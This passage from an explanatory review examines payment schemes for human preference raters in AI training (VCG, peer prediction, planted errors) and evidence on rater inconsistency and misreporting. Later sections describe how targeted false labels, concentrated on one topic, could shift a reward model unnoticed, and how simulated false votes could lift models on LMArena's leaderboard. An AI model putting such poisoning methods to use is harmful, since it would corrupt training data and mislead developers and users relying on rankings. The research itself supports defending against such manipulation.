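Effort matters only when the assistant is wrong, so raters gain less from checking when the assistant's error rate $p$ is smaller. Suppose catching a share $e$ of the errors costs the rater $e^2/2$ dollars of effort per label. Catching half the errors then costs the rater 12.5 cents per label. To make raters do this, the developer must pay 5 dollars per correct label if the assistant is wrong 10 percent of the time, 50 dollars if it is wrong 1 percent of the time, and 500 dollars if it is wrong 0.1 percent of the time.

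Bastani and Cachon described this problem in 2025 for simpler payment schemes. Yin and colleagues prove that it affects any scheme that bases pay only on accuracy, pays more for correct labels and never charges raters. As the assistant's error rate approaches zero, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit. The result covers ordinary gold questions and checks for agreement between raters.

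Peer payments can even reward copying. Under the payment rule for comparisons described above, raters who all copied an assistant that was right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would earn about 64 cents per comparison, compared with 43 cents for reading carefully. The developer would then learn only the assistant's judgements.

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. With a small probability, the interface shows a suggestion the developer knows is wrong, and the rater earns a bonus for correcting it. In the same example, planting errors in 5 percent of tasks and paying 10 dollars for each correction would make raters catch half the errors. The expected cost is 25 cents per task, however accurate the assistant is.

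Raters must not be able to recognise the planted errors, or they will check only those tasks. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected, since these look more natural than invented ones. For preference labels, the developer also needs comparisons with an agreed winner. If it uses only comparisons where the winner is obvious, raters can earn the bonus by catching blatant mistakes while accepting the assistant's opinion on the subtle ones.

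### Labels that reflect no settled preference

All these payments assume that raters have a view to report, or will form a reliable one if they read carefully. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often untrue. They draw on sixty years of behavioural research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

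Ghafouri and colleagues looked in PRISM and PluriHarms for cases in which the same person had scored very similar material more than once. In PRISM, people score the responses of language models. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. The researchers counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 20 percent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36 percent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. In a wider search of PRISM, covering about 44,000 pairs, 55 percent were inconsistent.

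Some of the differences are hard to explain as considered judgements. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, these are scores rather than preference labels, and someone who uses a 100-point scale loosely might still choose consistently between two responses.

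Ghafouri and colleagues examined how inconsistent raters affect majority decisions. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the themes on which three language models agreed. For each rater who had rated at least five prompts on a theme, they divided the variance of those ratings by the variance expected in a random selection of the same person's ratings. They counted a low ratio as consistent.

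They then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt, and classified the prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority classification for 18.6 percent of prompts. In an appendix, they report that, compared with panels drawn from everyone, the classification changed for 17 prompts when panels included only the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they included only the less consistent half. The more consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

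This shows that the choice of raters can change the result, but not that the excluded ratings were meaningless. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who rates every prompt about self-harm near 100 will have a low ratio, while one who distinguishes requests for prevention advice from requests for instructions will have a higher one. This could also explain part of the difference in average ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

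If a rater has no settled preference, payments for honesty cannot create one. VCG would at best elicit the value the rater constructs at that moment, even if they would construct a different one next week. Payments for effort help when inconsistencies come from inattention, but Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

They suggest asking each rater about 5 to 8 percent of the items twice and letting raters answer "unsure". Raters will use that option only if it pays at least as much as guessing. With Chen, Feng and Yu's payments, a guess earns nothing on average beyond any fixed fee, so the developer would not have to pay extra for an honest "unsure".

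### When participants do have a stake

The case against VCG is weaker when the people who give feedback are also affected by the result, as in the settings that Sun and colleagues and Landolt and colleagues study. These people can gain more from a false report than from the time they save by not reading what they rate. Park and colleagues think that charging raters is especially reasonable when everyone must share a single model.

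VCG can also reward effort when participants have a stake. Suppose Ana has not yet read any responses and reports no preference. The developer chooses Z, which is worth nothing to her. If she reads them and reports her true values, the developer chooses Y and she gains 4 dollars after her charge. Reading is therefore worth up to 4 dollars of her time, and it raises the group's total value by the same amount. But if she also discovered a factual error in Z that Ben and Cy had missed, VCG would not pay her for how that knowledge helps them, because her charge is calculated from the values they reported, even though her discovery would show those values to be mistaken.

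Peer prediction has the opposite weakness. Chen, Feng and Yu assume that raters care only about their pay and don't want to distort the ranking. But if the developer releases the model with the highest pooled score, Ana can gain by falsely labelling Y as better than X. If the developer scores that label against Ben and Cy's comparisons with Z, she earns zero whichever answer she gives, so the payment doesn't deter her from lying.

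Peer prediction also has equilibria in which the labels carry no information. If everyone else tosses a coin, every answer earns the same under Chen, Feng and Yu's rule, so a rater gains nothing by being the only one to read the responses. Raters would earn more if they all read carefully, but they would be better off only if the extra pay outweighed the effort. The agreement scheme for rankings is more vulnerable to this problem, because raters who all submit the same fixed ranking earn the highest possible score. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses separately for each rater, which prevents a rule such as "always rank the first response highest" but may not prevent raters from agreeing to favour the longest response.

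In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) consider services such as ChatGPT, which sometimes shows users two responses to their own question and asks which is better. Users know what they need, but they have no particular reason to answer carefully. The developer cannot give them gold questions because it does not choose what they ask.

Cai and Li instead generate the two responses with models of different strength. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response 70 percent of the time and a casual user picks at random, someone who picks it 60 percent of the time appears to be halfway between the two. The developer can then train only on labels from users who seem attentive. This method filters labels without paying for them, and the developer can mistake unusual tastes for carelessness. If the developer rewarded apparent attentiveness, users could earn more by learning to recognise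 the stronger model.

A developer could use different payments for different questions. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (Srinivasan and Morgenstern, 2021) combines an auction with peer prediction to address both excess demand for reviews and reviewers' lack of incentive to work hard. Coyne similarly recommends using a different procedure to label each aspect of a response. Gold questions could test whether raters apply company policy correctly, and peer prediction could reward careful judgements of accuracy. The developer would use VCG payments only for questions it wanted affected people to decide, such as how much a shared assistant should hedge its answers. Paying for agreement on those questions would be a mistake, since people with different values have good reason to disagree.

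## Whether raters would find profitable misreports, and what these would do to the model

Researchers who would accept near-truthfulness assume that raters would rarely find profitable lies, and that the few they found would do little harm. Those who redesign the algorithm or give up payments expect raters to find such lies, while those who would pay for effort worry more about carelessness. There is evidence on both assumptions, but most of it comes from laboratory games, simulations and deliberately altered datasets, and hardly any from people paid to label responses.

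### What a rater would have to know

The immediate effect of a false label is easy to predict. Suppose 75 of 100 labels favour response A over response B, which gives a best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap of 1.10. If one of those 75 raters labels B as better, the gap falls to 1.05. If the two responses were equally likely at the start and the penalty weight τ is 0.2, exact training then makes A 187 times as likely as B instead of 243 times. The effect on other prompts is much harder to predict, because the reward model generalises from each label to similar responses and the language model then learns from randomly sampled responses.

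VCG payments make a profitable lie harder to find. Without payments, Ana gains simply by exaggerating how much she likes X. With them, she gains from a lie only if it leads training to a model with a higher mixed total. To find such a lie in the shortlist example, Ana must know how the developer draws up the shortlist, roughly what Ben and Cy will report, and that Y would win if it were listed. In a real training run, she would have to know of a better model that the developer had missed and know which labels would lead training to it. Few people could work that out from a labelling screen, though a large customer with its own engineers might.

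Raters could also learn to misreport by trial and error if a lab regularly retrained its model and paid the same people each time. The simulated traders in the electricity auction described earlier did this when the algorithm was inaccurate. Raters would learn more slowly, since they would see only one result per training run and could not easily tell whether their own labels had changed their pay.

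People do adjust their feedback to steer a learner. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), participants trained a virtual dog to move between tiles. The researchers first told them, with examples, that the dog had so far been bad, alright or good at the task. Participants then rated its actions on a slider. For the same action, they tended to give positive feedback if the dog had been bad and negative feedback otherwise. They were trying to teach the dog, not to profit from a lie, but a method that treats each rating as a fixed opinion of the action would misinterpret the ratings. A rater who finds a chatbot too cautious might similarly favour a blunter answer than they want, to push the model in that direction.

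### Why worst-case difficulty gives little protection

Computer scientists have looked for voting rules that are too hard to manipulate. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick. Bartholdi and Orlin later showed that finding a useful false ballot can be computationally hard under the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidates one at a time.

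Nisan and Ronen object that, as far as they know, such results cover only the worst case. Even if no fast method finds a profitable lie in every election, a simple method may still find one in most. A manipulator only has to find a lie that beats honesty in the election at hand, and it need not be the best one.

In a small election, a voter can test every possible ballot. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues use a program that computes the winner for each one, given everyone else's ballots. With four candidates, there are only 24 possible rankings. A rater with 30 comparisons could submit more than a billion different sets of labels, and each test would take a training run, so this method would not work. But a rater could consider a much smaller set of lies. A rater who considers ten features, such as length or formality, and only exaggerating or hiding a taste for one of them, has 20 lies to compare.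 They could test these on a small open model, using guesses about the other raters' labels.

Limited information doesn't rule out manipulation either. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe an experiment by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who used more than 100,000 neural networks to study manipulation in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. With limited information, the networks learned to manipulate the Borda count relatively easily but had relative difficulty with instant-runoff voting. This suggests that standard reward models may be vulnerable, since their scores can amount to a Borda count. However, a network can practise on many elections with known rules, which a rater cannot do with a commercial training run.

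Raters could ask an AI assistant for help finding a profitable misreport. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a test of whether language models can spot a profitable false ballot, which has 600 elections under five voting rules. Their paper gives no results for any language model.

### How often people are honest under exact VCG

Even if training were exact, raters would have to recognise that honesty was best. Economists have tested this in laboratories, where they assign each participant a value in money and so know whether a report is true. Many of these experiments use the pivotal mechanism, which applies VCG with Clarke's rule to a yes-or-no decision about a shared project. Participants report positive or negative values, and the project goes ahead if the total is positive.

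Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, found that participants rarely reported their true values, and 13 of the 20 never did. They called the reason an open question. Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, describes their experiment as the first well-controlled laboratory test of the mechanism. Kawagoe and Mori later repeated the experiment and gave some participants a table of the payoffs from each choice, and those participants reported truthfully much more often.

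In *Secure Implementation Experiments*, Cason and colleagues compared the pivotal mechanism with a version of VCG that chooses how much of a shared good to provide. Healy tested a similar version alongside four other ways of funding a shared good, and participants made the same kind of decision repeatedly. The rates of honest reporting were as follows.

| Experiment | Mechanism | Honest reporting |
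|---|---|---|
| Attiyeh and colleagues | Pivotal | 10% of reports |
| Kawagoe and Mori | Pivotal, with a payoff table | 47% of reports |
| *Secure Implementation Experiments* | Pivotal, two participants | About half of pairs |
| *Secure Implementation Experiments* | VCG choosing an amount, two participants | 81% of pairs |
| Healy | VCG choosing an amount, repeated | Half of decisions |

The rates under the pivotal mechanism are low partly because many lies cost nothing. In the original example, Ana gets the same model at the same charge whether she reports 10 or 15 dollars for X. If she reported 15 every time, she would never learn from her results that this was a mistake. In the second mechanism that Cason and colleagues tested, any false report changed the amount provided and left the participant strictly worse off than an honest one.

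Costless lies can also combine into a bad result that no rater has a reason to change alone. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point out in *Secure implementation* that many truthful mechanisms have several Nash equilibria, meaning sets of reports from which no participant can gain by changing only their own. Some of these equilibria produce the wrong outcome, as in the earlier example of collusion, where Ben and Cy each report 20 dollars for Z. If Ben alone goes back to his true value of 8, Z still wins and he still pays nothing. Ben and Cy could therefore start making these reports, and continue, without agreeing to collude.

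Healy's results are more encouraging about the outcome. Participants who misreported under VCG mostly chose reports that earned them as much as honesty would have, given what the others had recently done, and VCG was still the most efficient of the five mechanisms. Frequent misreports therefore need not cause a large loss of efficiency, at least when they are close to harmless.

Second-price auctions have a similar problem. Saijo and colleagues list several experiments, including two by Kagel and colleagues, in which very few participants revealed their true values. A common mistake is to bid too much.

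### Mechanisms in which honesty is easier to see

The economist Shengwu Li offers an explanation for these mistakes. Suppose an item is worth 10 dollars to a bidder. An honest bid of 10 may win nothing, while a bid of 12 may win the item for 1 dollar. Comparing these two possibilities makes the higher bid look attractive, but whenever a bid of 12 wins the item for 1 dollar, a bid of 10 would too. To see that honesty is best, the bidder has to compare the two bids separately for each set of bids the others might make.

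Li calls a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if nobody needs to reason in this way. Whenever a participant could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of following it must be at least as good as the best result of departing. An auction with a rising price meets this condition. A bidder who values the item at 10 dollars gets nothing by leaving before the price reaches 10, and cannot lose money by staying until then. VCG for a shared model does not meet the condition. Ana's honest report may leave her with Z, which is worth nothing to her, while a false one may get her X at no charge if the others want it too.

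Li tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. In the last five of ten rounds of a sealed second-price auction, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest value by $4.99 on average, compared with $1.77 when the price rose on a clock. In another game, students ranked four cash prizes whose values they could see, and a priority order determined who received which. Listing the prizes from largest to smallest was always best, but 29 percent of lists were not in that order. When students instead took turns picking a prize, 7 percent of games ended differently than they would have if everyone had played their best strategy, compared with 36 percent when students submitted lists.

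Other researchers repeated the auctions in Berlin to find out which feature of the clock helped. About half of the improvement came from showing bidders a rising clock after they had submitted sealed bids. Letting them bid live accounted for 12 percent, which was not statistically significant, and showing them when others dropped out explained most of the rest. If this carried over to preference labelling, a developer could help raters without changing the mechanism, by showing them step by step how their reports led to a model and a charge.

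People also misreport when the stakes are high. In *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), Li discusses the programme that assigns medical graduates to US hospitals. Simulations suggest that about 1 in 10,000 applicants could gain by misreporting, and the programme prominently advises applicants to rank jobs in their true order. Even so, 17 percent of applicants said in a survey that they had not ranked jobs truthfully. Researchers also recruited medical students who had recently been through the process and paid them according to their results under the same algorithm. Of these students, 23 percent submitted a false ranking.

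These findings weaken the premise that people will report honestly when they have little to gain from manipulation. Some people misreport because they wrongly believe it helps, and reducing ε would not correct that belief.

### When explaining the payments makes people less honest

Explaining the payments in detail can make the problem worse. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) asked students for the probability that a computer had selected a red urn instead of a blue one. The screen had already shown them the correct probability, such as 8 in 10, so an honest participant only had to repeat it. Each answer determined the participant's chance of winning $8, and an honest answer maximized that chance.

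All the students learned that accurate answers gave them the best chance of winning, and some also saw the exact chances that each possible answer would give them. Students who saw these numbers gave false answers 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for those who did not. When the true probability was not 50 percent, the rates were 52.8 percent with the numbers and 20.3 percent without them.

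Seeing the numbers seems to have led people to answer closer to the middle. Suppose the true probability of red is 80 percent. An honest answer gives a 96 percent chance of winning if the urn is red and 36 percent if it is blue, or 84 percent overall. Answering 70 percent lowers the overall chance to 83 percent, but it looks like a good trade because the two chances become 91 and 51 percent. A calculator that worked out the overall chance reduced the rate of false answers only to 32.5 percent. Another group started without the numbers and after each round saw the chances they had earned. Their rate of false answers rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.1 percent in the last two.

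*Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), a review of such experiments by the same researchers, concludes that the most popular payment rules for eliciting beliefs discourage honest answers. These rules reward accurate probabilities, so the results apply more directly to schemes such as Hao and Duan's than to VCG. They still suggest that a developer should test any payment rule on people before assuming that raters will respond as the theory predicts.

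A developer could tell raters that honesty is best without showing them the payment formula. That advice would be correct with exact VCG, but with approximate training some raters would earn less by following it than by misreporting. The developer would not know how many without measuring how often misreporting is profitable. The organisers of the medical match can honestly give the same advice because misreporting so rarely helps participants.

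None of the participants in these payment experiments was labelling responses for a language model. Raters who label thousands of comparisons might learn more than students do in an hour, or might ignore the payments and answer the question on the screen.

### What a lone lie leaves behind

Whether a lie hurts the group depends on why the rater told it. Under exact VCG, a lone false report can never raise true welfare, because honest reports already produce the best outcome. With an imperfect search, a profitable lie always raises true welfare if every other rater is honest. Ana's lie, for example, raises it by putting Y on the shortlist.

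That lie still leaves a false record. The developer's data now show that Ana values Y at 11 dollars and prefers it to X, when in fact she values it at 7 dollars and prefers X. Several later uses of the data could go wrong:

- If the developer uses her labels to choose a personal assistant for Ana, it will pick Y instead of X, which costs her 3 dollars.
- An auditor who adds up the recorded values will conclude that Y is worth 22 dollars to the group instead of 18.
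- If a new model with a true value of 20 dollars becomes available, a developer who compares it with the old record will keep Y, and the group will lose 2 dollars.

A reward model could also carry the error to other prompts. If Y differs from X mainly by hedging more, the false label is evidence that Ana likes hedging, and the reward model may favour hedging in answers to questions she never saw. The VCG payment does not account for this, because the developer calculates it for one decision. Collecting new reports for each important decision would avoid the problem, but developers would lose the savings that make reusable datasets attractive.

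### When several people lie at once

The auction with Alice, Bob and Carol shows how several lies can do harm. The second-highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. Alice expects the others to bid honestly, so she bids 1.5 million to come second. Bob expects Alice to bid much lower, at 0.95 million, so he bids 0.97 million to come second behind Carol. Carol bids honestly.

| Situation | Alice's bid | Bob's bid | Carol's bid | Winner | Value to the winner |
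|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 2 | 1.7 | 1 | Bob | 1.7 |
| What Alice expects | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1 | Alice | 2 |
| What Bob expects | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1 | Bob | 1.7 |
| What happens | 1.5 | 0.97 | 1 | Carol | 1 |

Alice's lie would have given the item to the person who values it most if Bob had been honest. Bob's lie would also have worked if he had guessed Alice's bid correctly. Together, the two lies give the item to Carol for $0.97 million, and half of the best possible value is lost. The payments reward each bidder for improving the result given the others' bids, but neither Alice nor Bob knows what those bids will be.

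Simultaneous lies do not always cancel out in this way. If Ana, Ben and Cy all tell the lies that put Y first in the shortlist procedure, Y is the only model on the list and the developer releases it, which is the best result for the group. But in the earlier search from Z through X to Y, the three raters' lies together left the group worse off than honesty would have. The result depends on how the algorithm responds to the combined reports, which no single rater can see. Nisan and Ronen cite simulations by Carroll and Grosu (2005) in which misreports reduced efficiency when a mechanism assigned tasks to computers.

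### What false labels do to a reward model

Researchers have measured how false labels affect training by altering existing datasets. Their experiments show how much damage a given number of errors does, but not how many false labels strategic raters would produce or which comparisons they would mislabel.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports one such experiment with HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to half of the comparisons, chosen at random, and trained reward models on the result. With 10 percent of labels swapped, the reward model's accuracy on comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most quality checks to detect. The average difference between the scores of the better and the worse response was more sensitive, halving when about 16 percent of labels were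 swapped for DeBERTa, a small language model, and about 33 percent for the larger Gemma-2-2B.

The Bradley–Terry model explains this pattern. If raters honestly prefer A to B 90 percent of the time, their scores differ by 2.20. Swapping 10 percent of labels at random reduces A's share to 82 percent and the gap to 1.52. A still scores higher, so a test that only checks which response wins would not detect the change. For this pair, the smaller gap has the same effect as raising the penalty for drift by about 45 percent, so the language model learns less from the labels. When half the labels are false, they contain no information. In the experiment, the scores then followed response length, so even a reward model trained on noise would push a language model in a particular direction.

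*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a similar test with Llama-3.1-8B, in which the researchers replaced some labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3 to 80.4 percent when a quarter of the labels were random and to 75.7 percent when half were. Reward models can therefore tolerate a good deal of careless labelling.

Other results are less reassuring. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the researchers flipped labels with a probability that depended on the comparison. The accuracy of standard methods such as DPO and the quality of the trained models' text both fell sharply as the share of flipped labels rose. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that reward models tend to memorise wrong labels and that training the language model then amplifies the errors. This amplification can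 happen because, in the formula for the exact solution, a small penalty weight greatly magnifies any error in a score.

Strategic raters would have no reason to spread their lies at random. Suppose one topic accounts for 2 percent of all comparisons, and honest raters prefer a cautious answer to a blunt one 60 percent of the time. If 10 percent of all labels are wrong at random, the cautious answer still wins 58 percent of the time. But raters who want the blunt answer can reverse the result by changing just over a tenth of the labels on that topic. That is only about 0.2 percent of the dataset, so average accuracy would barely change.

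Public rankings of language models offer a closer parallel to deliberate misreporting. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated manipulation using more than 100,000 real votes from LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. Like the scores of a reward model, the ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry fit. False votes equal to at most about 10 percent of the total could lift some models by up to 20 places out of 55, and less than 2 percent could lift many by two or three places. Votes on comparisons without the favoured model could also help it, as expected from a method that behaves like a Borda count.

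Fleisig and colleagues also found that users could distort the ranking by choosing which prompts to submit, and note that this would bias later tests that reuse the prompts. Developers can prevent this by assigning comparisons to hired raters, but not if they collect labels from users' own conversations. The original votes came from real people but the manipulated ones were simulated, so the results measure how vulnerable the ranking is, not how often anyone exploits it.

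Developers can detect false labels with partial success. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a training method that estimates the probability that each label is wrong and corrects for it. After the researchers flipped 20 percent of the labels in a dataset, the average estimate was 47 percent for flipped labels and 20 percent for the others. In a pair of one flipped and one unflipped label, the flipped label had the higher estimate about 73 percent of the time. On unaltered comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled, a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9 percent of the labels. A developer who investigated every disagreement would therefore spend much of the time on labels that nobody had falsified.

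Strategic lies would probably be harder to detect than random flips, because a rater who pretends to have different tastes throughout a batch would give consistent answers. An honest rater with unusual opinions would look just as suspicious, and a developer who removed both would lose some of the disagreement it was paying raters to reveal.
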